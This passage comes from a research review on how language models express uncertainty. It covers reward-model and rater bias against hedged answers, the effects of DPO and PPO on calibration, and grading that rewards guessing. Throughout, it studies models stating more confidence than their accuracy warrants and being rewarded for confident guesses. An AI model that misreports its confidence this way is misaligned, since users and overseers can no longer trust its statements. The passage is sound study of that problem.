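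The scene on Station Road may also lead readers to apply the 30% to the whole story. If the water would reach the school in only a third of floods, the chance of children being cut off there is at most 10%. Detail can make a story seem more probable even though each added condition makes it less so. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this in 1983. They asked one group how probable it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people, and another how probable it was that an earthquake in California would cause such a flood. The second group gave higher estimates, even though the first group's question covered floods from any cause.

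The hedges add to the confusion because they refer to different things. "May" is about the rain, "appears" and "might" are about the ground, and "possible" and "could" are about damage if there is a flood. The forecast already includes the uncertainty about the rain and the ground. Suppose the river will overtop the wall only if the rain is heavy (a 60% chance) and the ground then fails to absorb it (a 50% chance). Multiplying these gives the 30%. A reader who treats "may" and "might" as further reasons for doubt could multiply by 60% and 50% again and get 9%. Another reader, who focuses on the boats, might think the chance is 60%.

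Either mistake could lead to a bad decision. A shopkeeper who should move stock whenever the chance of a flood is above 10% would leave it in place if they believed the chance was 9%. A café owner who should buy a flood barrier only when the chance is above 40% would buy one if they believed it was 60%.

Marking uncertainty in more detail might not solve the problem. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people medical answers with no uncertainty information, one score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or a colour on each uncertain word. The coloured words made people agree with the AI more often, and the scores for each step made them less likely to check other sources. None of the formats reliably improved accuracy. Perhaps marking a few words made the others look safer, though the colours showed how predictable each word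 was to the model, not whether the claim was true.

A better paragraph would state the main uncertainty once, include both outcomes, and give the vivid consequence its own probability:

> The river has a 30% chance of overtopping the flood wall in Millbrook between 6 p.m. on Friday and midnight on Sunday, and a 70% chance of staying behind it. These figures already allow for uncertainty about the rain and how much of it the ground will absorb. If the river overtops the wall, there is about a one-in-three chance that water will cut off the primary school, so the overall chance of the school being cut off is about 10%. The flood service will update its forecast at 9 a.m. on Saturday, and the new chance of overtopping will probably be between 10% and 60%.

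The range in the last sentence would have to come from the flood service, since the model can't calculate it from the 30%. It would help the café owner, who shouldn't buy the barrier on a 30% forecast but might need it on Saturday. If the barrier takes only an hour to install, the owner can wait for the update before deciding.

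## Whether human ratings and reward models penalise hedging

People mostly relied on Marvin's plain statements and looked up its hedged ones. Developers train chatbots partly on people's judgements of which answer is better, so if those people also mark hedged answers down, training could teach a model to leave out hedges. Most of the evidence concerns hedges about a model's own answers, so it is less clear whether raters would also mark down a supplied forecast such as "the chance of rain is 30%".

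### From a rating to an assistant

A base model only continues text. Developers usually train it first on examples of good answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning, and then begin preference training. Raters compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one. The developers use these choices to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score, R. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, give the usual loss, which training makes as small as possible on average:

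−log σ(R(chosen) − R(rejected))

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns a difference in scores into a probability. If the chosen answer scores one point higher, the reward model in effect predicts a 73% chance that a rater would choose it, and the loss is 0.31. If it scores one point lower, the predicted chance is 27% and the loss is 1.31.

The assistant then writes answers, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring ones more probable. A penalty of strength β discourages it from drifting too far from the model it started as. Another method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the assistant on the pairs without a separate reward model. In both cases, the ideal result for any two answers is

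new odds = old odds × e^(difference in reward/β)

Suppose raters choose the plain version of an answer over the hedged version 55% of the time. A reward model that has learned this preference exactly scores the plain version log(55/45) = 0.20 higher. If the assistant initially writes the two versions equally often, the effect of training depends on β.

| β | Share of answers hedged after training |
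|---|---|
| 1 | 45% |
| 0.5 | 40% |
| 0.1 | 12% |
| 0.05 | 2% |

With β at 1, the assistant hedges as often as raters choose hedged answers. With a smaller β, training favours the higher-scoring version more strongly than raters do, so a slight majority preference among raters becomes a strong tendency in the assistant. Real training usually stops short of this ideal, and the calculation leaves out everything else that affects an answer's score.

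The hedges that remained under such a penalty would still be informative. Suppose an assistant hedges 80% of its doubtful answers and 20% of the ones it is sure of. With β at 0.1, the penalty lowers these shares to 35% and 3%. A hedge is then a stronger sign of doubt than before, but most doubtful answers no longer have one.

### What raters chose

Zhou and colleagues looked for a bias against hedges in four collections of preference data used to train an open reward model. These included OpenAI's comparisons of summaries and of web-based answers, and Anthropic's ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness. One collection was synthetic, so people may not have made all the choices.

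| Wording | Share of chosen texts with it | Share of rejected texts with it | Of the texts with it, share chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedges | 4.47% | 5.02% | 47% |
| Strengtheners | 2.72% | 2.95% | 48% |

The last column is calculated from the other two and would be 50% if the wording made no difference. Raters were slightly biased against hedges but not in favour of boasting. With β at 0.1, even this slight bias could cut hedging from half of answers to about a quarter.

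When Zhou and colleagues compared pairs of texts directly, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than texts with strengtheners. They chose plain texts 9% more often than texts with strengtheners. If raters had judged only the wording, on a single scale, the gap between plain and hedged texts should have been about 17% (9% plus 8%), so the content of the texts probably mattered too.

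The reward model had a much stronger bias. It gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, strengtheners 0.82 and hedges −1.86. Taken literally, the 5.89-point gap between plain statements and hedges means that a rater would choose the plain statement 99.7% of the time. The raters' actual choices were far less lopsided. The test may explain some of the difference. The questions asked for capital cities, and the responses were apparently just opening phrases such as "I think it's", so the reward model had very little text to score.

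Zhou and colleagues also compared models at different stages of training, using prompts that mostly asked for an expression of certainty. In the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families, base models used more hedges than strengtheners, and preference-trained models did the opposite. A GPT-3 model with only supervised fine-tuning behaved like the base model.

This fits the reward scores. A prompt that asks for a hedge or a strengthener discourages plain statements, and the reward model scored strengtheners higher than hedges. But developers often change several things between versions of a model, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of preference training. The comparison is also dated, since the researchers tested these models in 2023.

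### Whether hedged answers are simply worse

Raters may have good reason to reject hedged answers, since these were less accurate in two studies. When Zhou and colleagues gave nine assistants multiple-choice questions, 32% of the hedged answers were right, compared with 53% of the answers that expressed certainty. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports a similar gap, with 64.0% of hedged answers wrong, compared with 40.2% of unhedged ones.

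Suppose a rater compares a hedged answer with an unhedged one, and whether one is right doesn't depend on whether the other is. Using the 2026 figures, there is a 38% chance that only the unhedged answer is right and a 14% chance that only the hedged one is. A rater who cared only about accuracy would therefore choose the unhedged answer in 73% of the pairs with exactly one right answer. Counting hedges in chosen and rejected answers can't show whether a rater dislikes hedging or just prefers accurate answers.

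Hedged answers can also be less useful. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) told models to answer either authoritatively or "in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way". One cautious model, asked how to make sloe gin, replied that it didn't know much about that but could explain how to make regular gin. The cautious instruction raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%. Earlier in the study, refusing had lowered an answer's rating more than any other fault.

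However, raters also seem to judge the same kind of mistake differently depending on the tone. Hosking and colleagues removed the refusals and compared their own careful annotations of errors with those of crowdworkers. The crowdworkers missed more factual errors when an answer was assertive. The researchers found fewer factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, probably because the cautious answers were shorter, but the crowdworkers reported more. The researchers acknowledge that their annotations weren't strictly unbiased.

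Adding a hedge to an otherwise similar message can have the same effect. In an experiment in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), misplaced hedges lowered the average correctness rating people gave an AI's correct messages from about 82 to 59 out of 100. Someone who can't check a message can reasonably treat a hedge as a warning. But if that person's ratings are used to train the model, it gets less reward for expressing doubt about an answer that turns out to be right.

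Statistics can remove some of these confounds from existing ratings. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) describes an analysis of 15,000 comparisons in which GPT-4 judged how the answers differed in assertiveness and other features. A regression estimated the effect of each feature with the others held equal. This works only for features that GPT-4 judged correctly, so errors it missed could still make hedging look worse than it is.

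### Whether raters have settled preferences

Some ratings may not reflect any real preference. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a person who rated the same exchange ("Hello", followed by "Hi there! How can I help you today?") at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Another person, rating harmfulness, gave 100 to one request about sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to another that meant the same thing but used a different technical phrase. In that set of harm ratings, 29% of ratings of equivalent requests differed by more than 15 points.

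Ghafouri and colleagues use decades of survey research to explain inconsistent ratings. People often answer questions they have no opinion on, or form one on the spot from whatever they notice. The researchers accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better, and that nobody has yet shown whether filtering out inconsistent ratings improves reward models.

Random ratings would make a dislike of hedging look weaker than it is, but would not create one. If two thirds of ratings are considered judgements that favour unhedged answers 60% of the time, and the rest are random, unhedged answers will win only 57% of the time overall.

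Opinions that raters form on the spot are more of a problem, because raters can easily notice "I'm not sure" but have to work to find a factual error. Hosking and colleagues' raters agreed with one another much less about factual errors than about refusals (0.64 and 0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). A rater who marks down a hedge after a quick look might still want a medical chatbot to express uncertainty. Researchers could test this by showing people the same pair of answers twice, the second time with the errors marked. If the penalty for hedging disappeared, that would mean it came from hurried rating rather than a settled preference.

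### Confidence scores attached to identical answers

Researchers can test the effect of a numerical confidence score more easily than that of a hedge because they can change the number without rewriting the answer. Leng and colleagues took pairs of answers from RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, and attached random confidence scores, from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low. When two copies of an answer differed only in this score, the reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the copy with the higher score, even if the answer was the rejected one in its original pair.

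Since the answers were identical, a difference in quality can't explain this result. The result also doesn't show that raters like high scores, because preference data rarely include them. The reward models may have a bias against hedges that carries over to numbers, or they may have learned from other texts that a 9 is better than a 2.

Leng and colleagues developed two corrections for PPO, a common algorithm for training an assistant with a reward model. The first, PPO-M, gives the reward model further training on answers with high and low scores attached. It minimises the average of

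−log σ(R(chosen, high) − R(chosen, low)) − log σ(R(rejected, low) − R(rejected, high))

so the reward model learns to prefer high confidence in chosen answers and low confidence in rejected ones.

The second correction, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores. It removes the stated confidence from an answer, gets the reward r̂ for what remains, and compares this with a running average of recent rewards, Δ. The adjusted reward is

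r = r̂ + w(r̂ − Δ)(s − 0.5)

where s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, and w is 2. If an answer is one point better than average and the assistant states 90% confidence, it gains 2 × 1 × 0.4 = 0.8 points. If the answer is one point worse than average, the same confidence costs it 0.8 points.

Neither method requires the right answers, so both are easy to use. But they also encourage confidence in answers that raters like or the reward model scores highly, some of which will be wrong. PPO-C has the further problem that its adjustment is proportional to s − 0.5, so when the expected reward is above average, an assistant does best by stating 100% confidence, even if 70% would be accurate. The Brier score avoids this problem because it rewards honest probabilities.

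The next table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that answered without writing out its reasoning. CommonsenseQA tests everyday knowledge, and TruthfulQA contains questions that invite popular misconceptions.

| Training | CommonsenseQA: accuracy | CommonsenseQA: calibration error | TruthfulQA: accuracy | TruthfulQA: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 72% | 0.21 | 41% | 0.46 |
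| Ordinary PPO | 76% | 0.17 | 47% | 0.43 |
| PPO-M | 77% | 0.12 | 47% | 0.40 |
| PPO-C | 77% | 0.05 | 45% | 0.35 |

Both corrections reduced calibration error with little change in accuracy. They seem to have done this mainly by lowering the assistant's confidence overall. If a model is overconfident throughout, its average stated confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error. On CommonsenseQA, that sum is about 94% for ordinary PPO, 89% for PPO-M and 82% for PPO-C. The corrections did not make stated confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones. AUROC was 0.58 for ordinary PPO and PPO-C and 0.56 for PPO-M.

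A version of PPO-M for DPO did better on AUROC in some tests. It raised AUROC from 0.53 to 0.72 for a Mistral model solving school mathematics problems with written reasoning.

Leng and colleagues' results for Llama don't support their claim that ordinary PPO made calibration worse than supervised fine-tuning alone. Llama's calibration error was lower after PPO in nine of twelve comparisons. On school mathematics with written reasoning, for example, the error fell from 0.44 to 0.26 as accuracy rose from 55% to 74%. Adding the error to the accuracy puts the model's stated confidence close to 100% both before and after PPO, so its calibration improved because it got better at mathematics, not because it stated lower confidence.

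### Current reward models

Newer reward models still penalise hedges. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five, including one that led a public ranking at the time. The oldest was the model that Zhou and colleagues had examined. The researchers gave each model direct answers, such as "The answer is 12", and hedged ones, such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is 12". They argued that a reward model capable of doing the task should rank the answers like this:

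right and direct ≥ right and hedged ≥ wrong and hedged ≥ wrong and direct

An assistant trained with this ranking gains by hedging a wrong answer and loses by hedging a right one. If the gain is b, the loss is a and the chance of being right is p, hedging increases its expected reward when (1 − p)b > pa. If a and b are equal, this happens only when p is below 50%. To encourage hedging when p is 70%, a developer would have to make the gain more than twice as large as the loss. The ranking therefore rules out the worst incentives but doesn't ensure that hedges match the assistant's confidence.

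None of the five models followed the ranking reliably. Fein and colleagues used four sets of questions, covering mathematics, academic subjects, general knowledge and a mixture of reasoning tasks. The second column below gives the lowest and highest results from the four sets.

| Reward model | How often it preferred a hedged wrong answer to a direct wrong one | Fall in accuracy when the right answer was hedged, in points | Fall after correction |
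|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa (the oldest) | 27–39% | 9.4 | −3.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 2–10% | 30.6 | −1.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 3–24% | 23.1 | 1.8 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 6–63% | 22.6 | 0.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 1–10% | 27.1 | 0.8 |

All five reward models scored direct wrong answers higher than hedged wrong ones, except that AllenAI's model scored the hedged ones higher on the general-knowledge questions. Hedging the right answer reduced the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. On school mathematics, the top-ranked model, Skywork-Llama-8B, scored a direct wrong answer higher than a hedged right one about 73% of the time.

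The oldest model was close to guessing on some of these tasks even without hedges, so it had less accuracy to lose. Its smaller fall therefore doesn't mean that it was less biased against hedged answers.

### Removing the hedging direction

Fein and colleagues corrected the models without retraining them. They ran each reward model on pairs of answers that differed only in the hedge and recorded its activations just before it produced a score. Subtracting the average activations for direct answers from the average for hedged ones gave a "hedging direction", which they scaled to length 1 and called p. They then removed this direction from the activations h of each new answer:

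new h = h − α(p·h)p

The product p·h measures how far the activations extend in the hedging direction. When α is 1, the formula removes that component completely and leaves everything at right angles to the hedging direction unchanged. The model then scores the answer using the remaining activations.

The correction nearly eliminated the average accuracy penalty for hedged right answers and made the models' preferences more sensible. On academic questions, Skywork-Llama-8B had originally preferred the direct version of the right answer to the hedged one about 99% of the time, whether or not it had ranked the answers correctly. After the correction, it did so 65% of the time when it had ranked them correctly and 34% when it hadn't. The fixed penalty on hedges had obscured useful information about the model's uncertainty. Average accuracy on a broader test, RewardBench 2, stayed at 70.1%.

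The same method was less reliable for confidence labels. The researchers attached "low", "medium" or "high" to each right answer and measured the correlation between the label a model scored highest and whether it had scored that answer above the wrong ones. Removing the directions for these labels raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B, apparently because the directions there contained useful information as well as bias. Removing only half of them (α = 0.5) left the Llama model's correlation at 0.35.

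Fein and colleagues didn't train an assistant with the reward models they had corrected for hedging, so the effect on an assistant's wording is unknown. A reward model that is too lenient towards hedging could also lead an assistant to hedge everything. To prevent this, the method for training image-captioning models in *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) penalises excessive hedging. Each hedge above a free allowance multiplies the reward by about 0.905, so ten extra hedges reduce it to 37%. The penalty depends only on the number of hedges, not on whether they were justified.

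### Fluency, length and confidence

*The Polite Liar* (2025), an essay on dishonesty in language models, claims that in preference data "fluency and confidence are rewarded". These could be separate effects, since a fluent sentence can express doubt ("I think the bridge opened in 1932, but I'd check").

A preference for fluent writing could still reduce hedging, because a hedge adds words and delays the answer. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) finds that voters on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers, generally favour clarity, thoroughness, accuracy and conciseness. Someone who values conciseness might prefer "The bridge opened in 1932" to a hedged version even if they don't mind expressions of doubt.

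Reward models can be biased against long answers as well as towards them. Fein and colleagues had a model solve school mathematics problems and then rewrite its right answers at greater length, from an average of 171 words to 477. The rewriting raised the oldest reward model's accuracy in choosing right answers over wrong ones from 50% to 84%, which shows a clear bias towards long answers. It lowered the accuracy of AllenAI's model from 81% to 56% and Skywork-Qwen-8B's from 85% to 71%. The developers of these newer models had tried to remove the bias towards length and seem to have overcorrected. Part of the newer models' penalty for hedges might therefore be a penalty for extra words, although a short opening phrase adds far fewer words than the rewriting did.

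Fein and colleagues also tested whether reward models give higher rewards to text in the style of particular language models. They measured how predictable a text was to one language model, then subtracted how predictable it typically was to the others. The correlation between this measure and the reward averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, though it reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. This result can't show whether reward models give higher rewards to fluent writing in general, because the subtraction removes the predictability that the language models share.

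We also can't learn much about the effect of fluency from ratings if all the answers are fluent. In Hosking and colleagues' first study, fewer than 1% of answers contained grammar or spelling errors, so these errors had no measurable effect on the ratings. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the preferences a dataset can measure from those its raters actually express. Its method automatically finds human-readable features in the answers, without researchers guessing in advance which ones matter. It could show whether a dataset contains enough variation in hedging or fluency to test the effect of either.

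Hosking and colleagues came closest to separating style from confidence, by using different instructions to vary complexity and assertiveness. Quality ratings correlated with assertiveness at 0.68 and with complexity at 0.53. But complexity isn't the same as fluency, and the effects of complexity and assertiveness overlapped because raters tended to find simple answers less assertive.

A better experiment would vary fluency and confidence independently while keeping the facts and the length almost the same.

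| | Plain | Hedged |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent | In short, water boils at a lower temperature on mountains because the air pressure is lower. | I think water boils at a lower temperature on mountains because the air pressure is lower. |
| Awkward | In short, on mountains the water it boils at temperature lower because lower is the air pressure. | I think on mountains the water it boils at temperature lower because lower is the air pressure. |

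Adding "in short" to the plain versions gives them as many words as the hedged ones. Four more versions would be the same except that "higher temperature" replaces "lower temperature", which makes them false. One group of people would check that the versions sounded as fluent and confident as intended. Other people and several reward models would rate their quality.

If fluent versions averaged 7 out of 10 and awkward ones 5, while plain and hedged versions both averaged 6, raters would be rewarding fluency but, on average, not penalising hedging. Comparing the true and false versions would show whether they penalised hedging more or less in right answers than in wrong ones.

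Researchers could then train two copies of the same assistant, one on pairs of answers that differ only in fluency and the other on pairs that differ only in confidence. If the copy trained on fluency also stopped hedging on questions it often gets wrong, a preference for fluent writing would be enough to make an assistant sound too sure.

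## Whether preference training or something else makes models overconfident

If a reward model gives hedged answers lower scores, that is a reason to suspect that preference training makes assistants overconfident, but it doesn't prove it. An assistant may have been overconfident before preference training, or another part of its training may have had a larger effect.

| Step | Evidence it needs |
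|---|---|
| Raters or reward models score confident wording above hedged wording | Scores for answers that differ only in wording |
| Preference training makes the assistant more confident | The same model just before and just after that stage |
| Confidence rises by more than accuracy does | Calibration on questions with known answers |
| The bias in the scores causes the rise | Two copies of a model, one trained with the bias removed |

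The evidence for the first step is strong for reward models and weaker for human raters. Most research on the other steps measures output probabilities, which users rarely see. A model can give an answer a probability of 99% and still write "I think", so a rise in these probabilities doesn't prove that the wording has changed.

### Models before and after training

Base models are often well calibrated. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) offers the explanation that training should remove calibration errors that are easy to fix. A base model's loss is −log of the probability it gave to the text that came next. Suppose a model gives 70% to one of two possible answers on questions where that answer is right 60% of the time. Its average loss is 0.696, and lowering the 70% to 60% would reduce the loss to 0.673.

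The researchers tested models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters by sampling several answers to each question and grouping those with the same meaning. Base models were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but models with further training were not.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) had already documented this loss in a leading model, with plots of confidence against accuracy before and after post-training. Few developers have published such results since. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, checked the reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results. The newer evidence therefore comes mostly from open models, many of them small.

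In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared five open assistants with their base models on 22,267 factual questions. They counted an answer as confident if its tokens had an average probability of at least 95%. Of the base models' confident answers, 3–4% were wrong, compared with 11–26% of the assistants'. The assistants were also confident and right more often, so training had raised their confidence in both right and wrong answers.

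To see which stage was responsible, the researchers tested Tülu 3, a version of Llama 3.1 8B whose developers released a copy of the model from every stage of training.

| Stage | Confident wrong answers | Share of confident answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63 | 4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 258 | 8% |
| DPO | 621 | 12% |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 852 | 13% |

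Preference training (the DPO stage) probably contributed, but confident errors were rising before it and kept rising after it. The last stage rewarded answers that a program could verify, so raters' preferences can't explain that part of the increase. Each stage also used different data, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the training method from the effect of the examples. The counts are also rough, since the same base model has 63 confident errors in this comparison and 38 in another.

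In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) trained three copies of a small Qwen model on the same data from seven tasks, one with supervised fine-tuning, one with DPO and one with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. They measured confidence from the probabilities the model assigned to the answer options, or to "Yes" when they asked it whether its answer was correct.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
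|---|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 78% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 81% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

GRPO and DPO both reduced calibration error, and only DPO lowered AUROC, although Xie and colleagues say that both methods degraded the model's confidence. The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the experiment couldn't show whether that training had caused its initial miscalibration. It does show that supervised training can improve calibration much more than GRPO or DPO can with the same data.

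The repair made the model's confidence more useful for deciding when to look up an answer. The researchers had each model look up trivia answers whenever its confidence was below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 10% to 90% increased the share of answers the starting model looked up from 25% to only 31%, because most of its confidence scores were close to 0 or 1. For the repaired model, the share rose from 2% to 84%. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) also used further fine-tuning to reduce a DPO model's calibration error from 0.195 to 0.024.

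### Why output probabilities lose their meaning

After preference training, an output probability reflects how strongly the assistant favours an answer, which can be very different from the chance that the answer is right. Suppose a model gives 60% to "1932" and 40% to "1933" as the year a bridge opened, and is right 60% of the time on such questions. If the reward model scores "1932" 0.2 points higher and β is 0.1, training that reaches its optimum multiplies the odds by e², from 1.5 to about 11. The probability of "1932" rises to 92%, although the assistant has learned nothing new about the bridge.

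This is reasonable behaviour for an assistant that has to give one date, since it should always choose the more likely one. But anyone who reads the 92% as a forecast will be overconfident by 32 points. In this example, that can happen even if raters don't dislike hedging.

DPO can keep pushing the odds of the chosen and rejected answers apart because its loss always falls a little further as the gap widens. Huang and colleagues tested this by training a Mistral assistant on the same preference data for ten passes, with and without a cap on the gap. Without the cap, confident errors rose from 1,630 after one pass to 2,409 after eight, and accuracy fell from 47.6% to 43.8%. With the cap, the model made 1,559 confident errors after eight passes, and its accuracy hadn't changed.

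The unlimited gap therefore caused some of this model's confident errors, at least under heavy training. After a single pass, however, the cap prevented only 39 errors, and ordinary DPO barely raised the count from the starting model's 1,615. A Qwen model showed no runaway growth in the gap.

This sharpening doesn't necessarily affect the confidence a model states. A model that writes "1932" nearly every time can still write "I'm 60% sure", because the percentage is a separate piece of text. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) found that the stated confidence of ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude was usually better calibrated than their output probabilities, often with about half the calibration error.

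That is no longer a safe rule. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, August 2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on three sets of multiple-choice questions. The tuned versions' output probabilities were worse calibrated than the base versions' in all nine comparisons, while their stated confidence was better calibrated in six. But the tuned versions' stated confidence was still worse calibrated than their output probabilities in eight cases and tied in the ninth. These models are much smaller than the ones Tian and colleagues tested, so both results could be right.

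### Supervised examples and the chat format

Instruction tuning trains a model to follow requests and usually starts with supervised fine-tuning. Proskurina and colleagues found that instruction tuning raised stated confidence in every comparison. Llama's average stated confidence on school science questions rose from 49% to 90%, while its accuracy stayed at 82%. But they tested released assistants, whose training often includes preference data, so they couldn't isolate the effect of the supervised examples. The first stage of Tülu 3 is better evidence that such examples can raise confidence too far.

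One possible reason is that people who write example answers usually know the facts. A model that doesn't know them may learn to answer anyway, in the same plain tone. Supervised training had the opposite effect in Xie and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because their examples also asked whether an answer was correct, which gave the model practice in spotting mistakes.

The chat template, which marks which text comes from the user and which from the assistant, also affects confidence. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested six open assistants on multiple-choice questions with and without the template. Without it, the assistants' calibration error was on average 13 points higher than the base models'. Using the template added nearly 3 more points.

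The template mattered much more in Huang and colleagues' test, where models had to produce the answers themselves. Removing it eliminated about half of the increase in confident errors for a Mistral model, two thirds for a Qwen model and 85% for a Llama model. Huang and colleagues attribute most of the increase to changes in the models' weights, but their figures barely support this for Mistral and don't support it for Qwen or Llama.

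### Answers presented as the model's own

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also tested whether models trust an answer more when it appears to be their own. They put the same answer either in the assistant's earlier message or in the user's, then asked the model how likely the answer was to be correct. For the six open models, average confidence was 16 to 27 points higher when the answer was in the assistant's message, depending on how the researchers asked. For GPT-5.2, it was 8 to 22 points higher.

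The researchers asked about all four options for each question, so a consistent model's confidence would add up to 100%. The totals averaged 135–243% when the options came from the user and were even higher, at 198–315%, when they came from the assistant. The effect also appeared in mathematics and in questions without options.

This is a controlled experiment because only the answer's apparent author changes. One version of the prompt also changed "the answer" to "your answer", which is another way of telling the model that it wrote the answer. A model may treat having given an answer as evidence that the answer is correct, which would be a poor inference here because the researchers had supplied the answers.

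The researchers didn't repeat the experiment after each stage of training, so they can't say whether preference training or something else creates the effect. But the experiment does suggest an easy correction. Software can copy the model's answer into a user message before asking for the model's confidence.

### Grading that rewards guessing

Many tests score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer. Adam Kalai and colleagues argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025, discussed by Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense) that this rewards models for guessing.

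Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions. Both can answer 60 correctly and have a 20% chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly. The first outputs "I don't know" for those 40 and scores 60. The second guesses on all 40, gets eight right and scores 68. The second model ranks higher despite giving 32 false answers.

If a wrong answer cost one point, the second model would score only 68 − 32 = 36. More generally, if a wrong answer costs c points and the chance of being right is p, guessing pays when

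p > c/(1 + c)

so a penalty of one point discourages guesses below 50%, and a penalty of three points discourages those below 75%.

This explains why a model might guess but not why it would sound sure, because a grader who checks only the date gives "1932" and "probably 1932" the same mark. The rise in confident errors during Tülu 3's last stage fits the argument, since that stage rewarded right answers, but nobody trained a second copy with a penalty for wrong ones to test this. Reinforcement learning doesn't have to make calibration worse. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that training with rewards for accurate confidence lowered calibration error, though it also lowered AUROC.

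### Imitation of confident text

Models may also learn to sound sure from the text they train on. People usually write about when a bridge opened only if they know the date or have looked it up. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that models' overconfident percentages might come from imitating how people express uncertainty.

If imitation of training text were the main cause, base models would already be overconfident. But in Proskurina and colleagues' study, the base models' average stated confidence was below their accuracy in eight of nine comparisons. This is weak evidence against imitation, because the base models may not have processed the request for a percentage as a question about their own answers. Imitation could also affect a model's tone without affecting its numbers. A direct test would be to train two small models on the same facts, written plainly for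 one and with hedges for the other.

### Models that hedge too much

Some assistants aren't confident enough. In Proskurina and colleagues' study, an instruction-tuned Qwen model got 82.5% of everyday-knowledge questions right, but its stated confidence averaged only 39%. The base model's averaged 27%, so training raised confidence and brought it closer to the model's actual accuracy.

Asking a model for more caution can also make it hedge in the wrong places. When Huang and colleagues told a Llama model to express uncertainty, it made only 5.6% fewer confident errors but kept just 65% of its right answers. Models similarly fall back on middling phrases such as "somewhat certain" when they describe a supplied forecast.

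These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that training makes models too sure of everything. But the same habit can cause both kinds of error, since a model that always uses the same moderate hedge is overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones.

Reasoning models might state their confidence more accurately, because they can try an answer and check it first. The evidence is indirect, since the two studies described here measured probabilities rather than stated confidence. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) reports that after reinforcement learning, token probabilities were a good guide to which finished chains of reasoning were reliable, but were poorly calibrated before the reasoning began. Nakkiran and colleagues found that written reasoning spoiled calibration even in base models, and they think this is because it is hard to predict an answer before working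 it out. Both results are a good reason to ask a model how sure it is after it has finished reasoning.

### Which causes experiments have isolated

Researchers have isolated some of these causes by changing one thing at a time, but for others they have only a correlation or a plausible argument.

| Possible cause | Isolated by experiment? | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| DPO widening the gap between answers without limit | Yes, under heavy training | The same training with and without a cap |
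| Reward models' bias towards high confidence scores | Partly | Leng and colleagues' corrections lowered confidence, but it was already too high before preference training |
| Raters' dislike of hedges | No | Correlations in preference data |
| Supervised examples | No | Tülu 3's first stage, which changed the data and the method together |
| The chat template | Yes, but its effect varies widely | The same models with and without it |
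| Presenting an answer as the model's own | Yes | The same answers in different messages |
| Grading that rewards guessing | No | Expected scores, and Tülu 3's last stage |
| Imitation of confident text | No | A suggestion in earlier work |

### The "polite liar"

*The Polite Liar* attributes nearly all of models' overconfidence to preference training. The essay borrows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between a liar, who must keep track of the truth to hide it, and a bullshitter, who doesn't care what is true. Raters reward answers that seem helpful, so on this view models learn to sound confident whether or not they have the information to support their answers. For example, a chatbot with no access to delivery records might answer that a package will arrive in "3-5 business days".

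Models' confidence after training is still a useful guide to their accuracy, which suggests that training doesn't teach them to assert things regardless of what they know. Huang and colleagues' assistants were right in 74–89% of their confident answers, compared with 38–48% of all their answers. After ten passes of DPO, a probe of a Mistral model could separate its right answers from its confident errors about as well as a probe of the base model could (AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.81).

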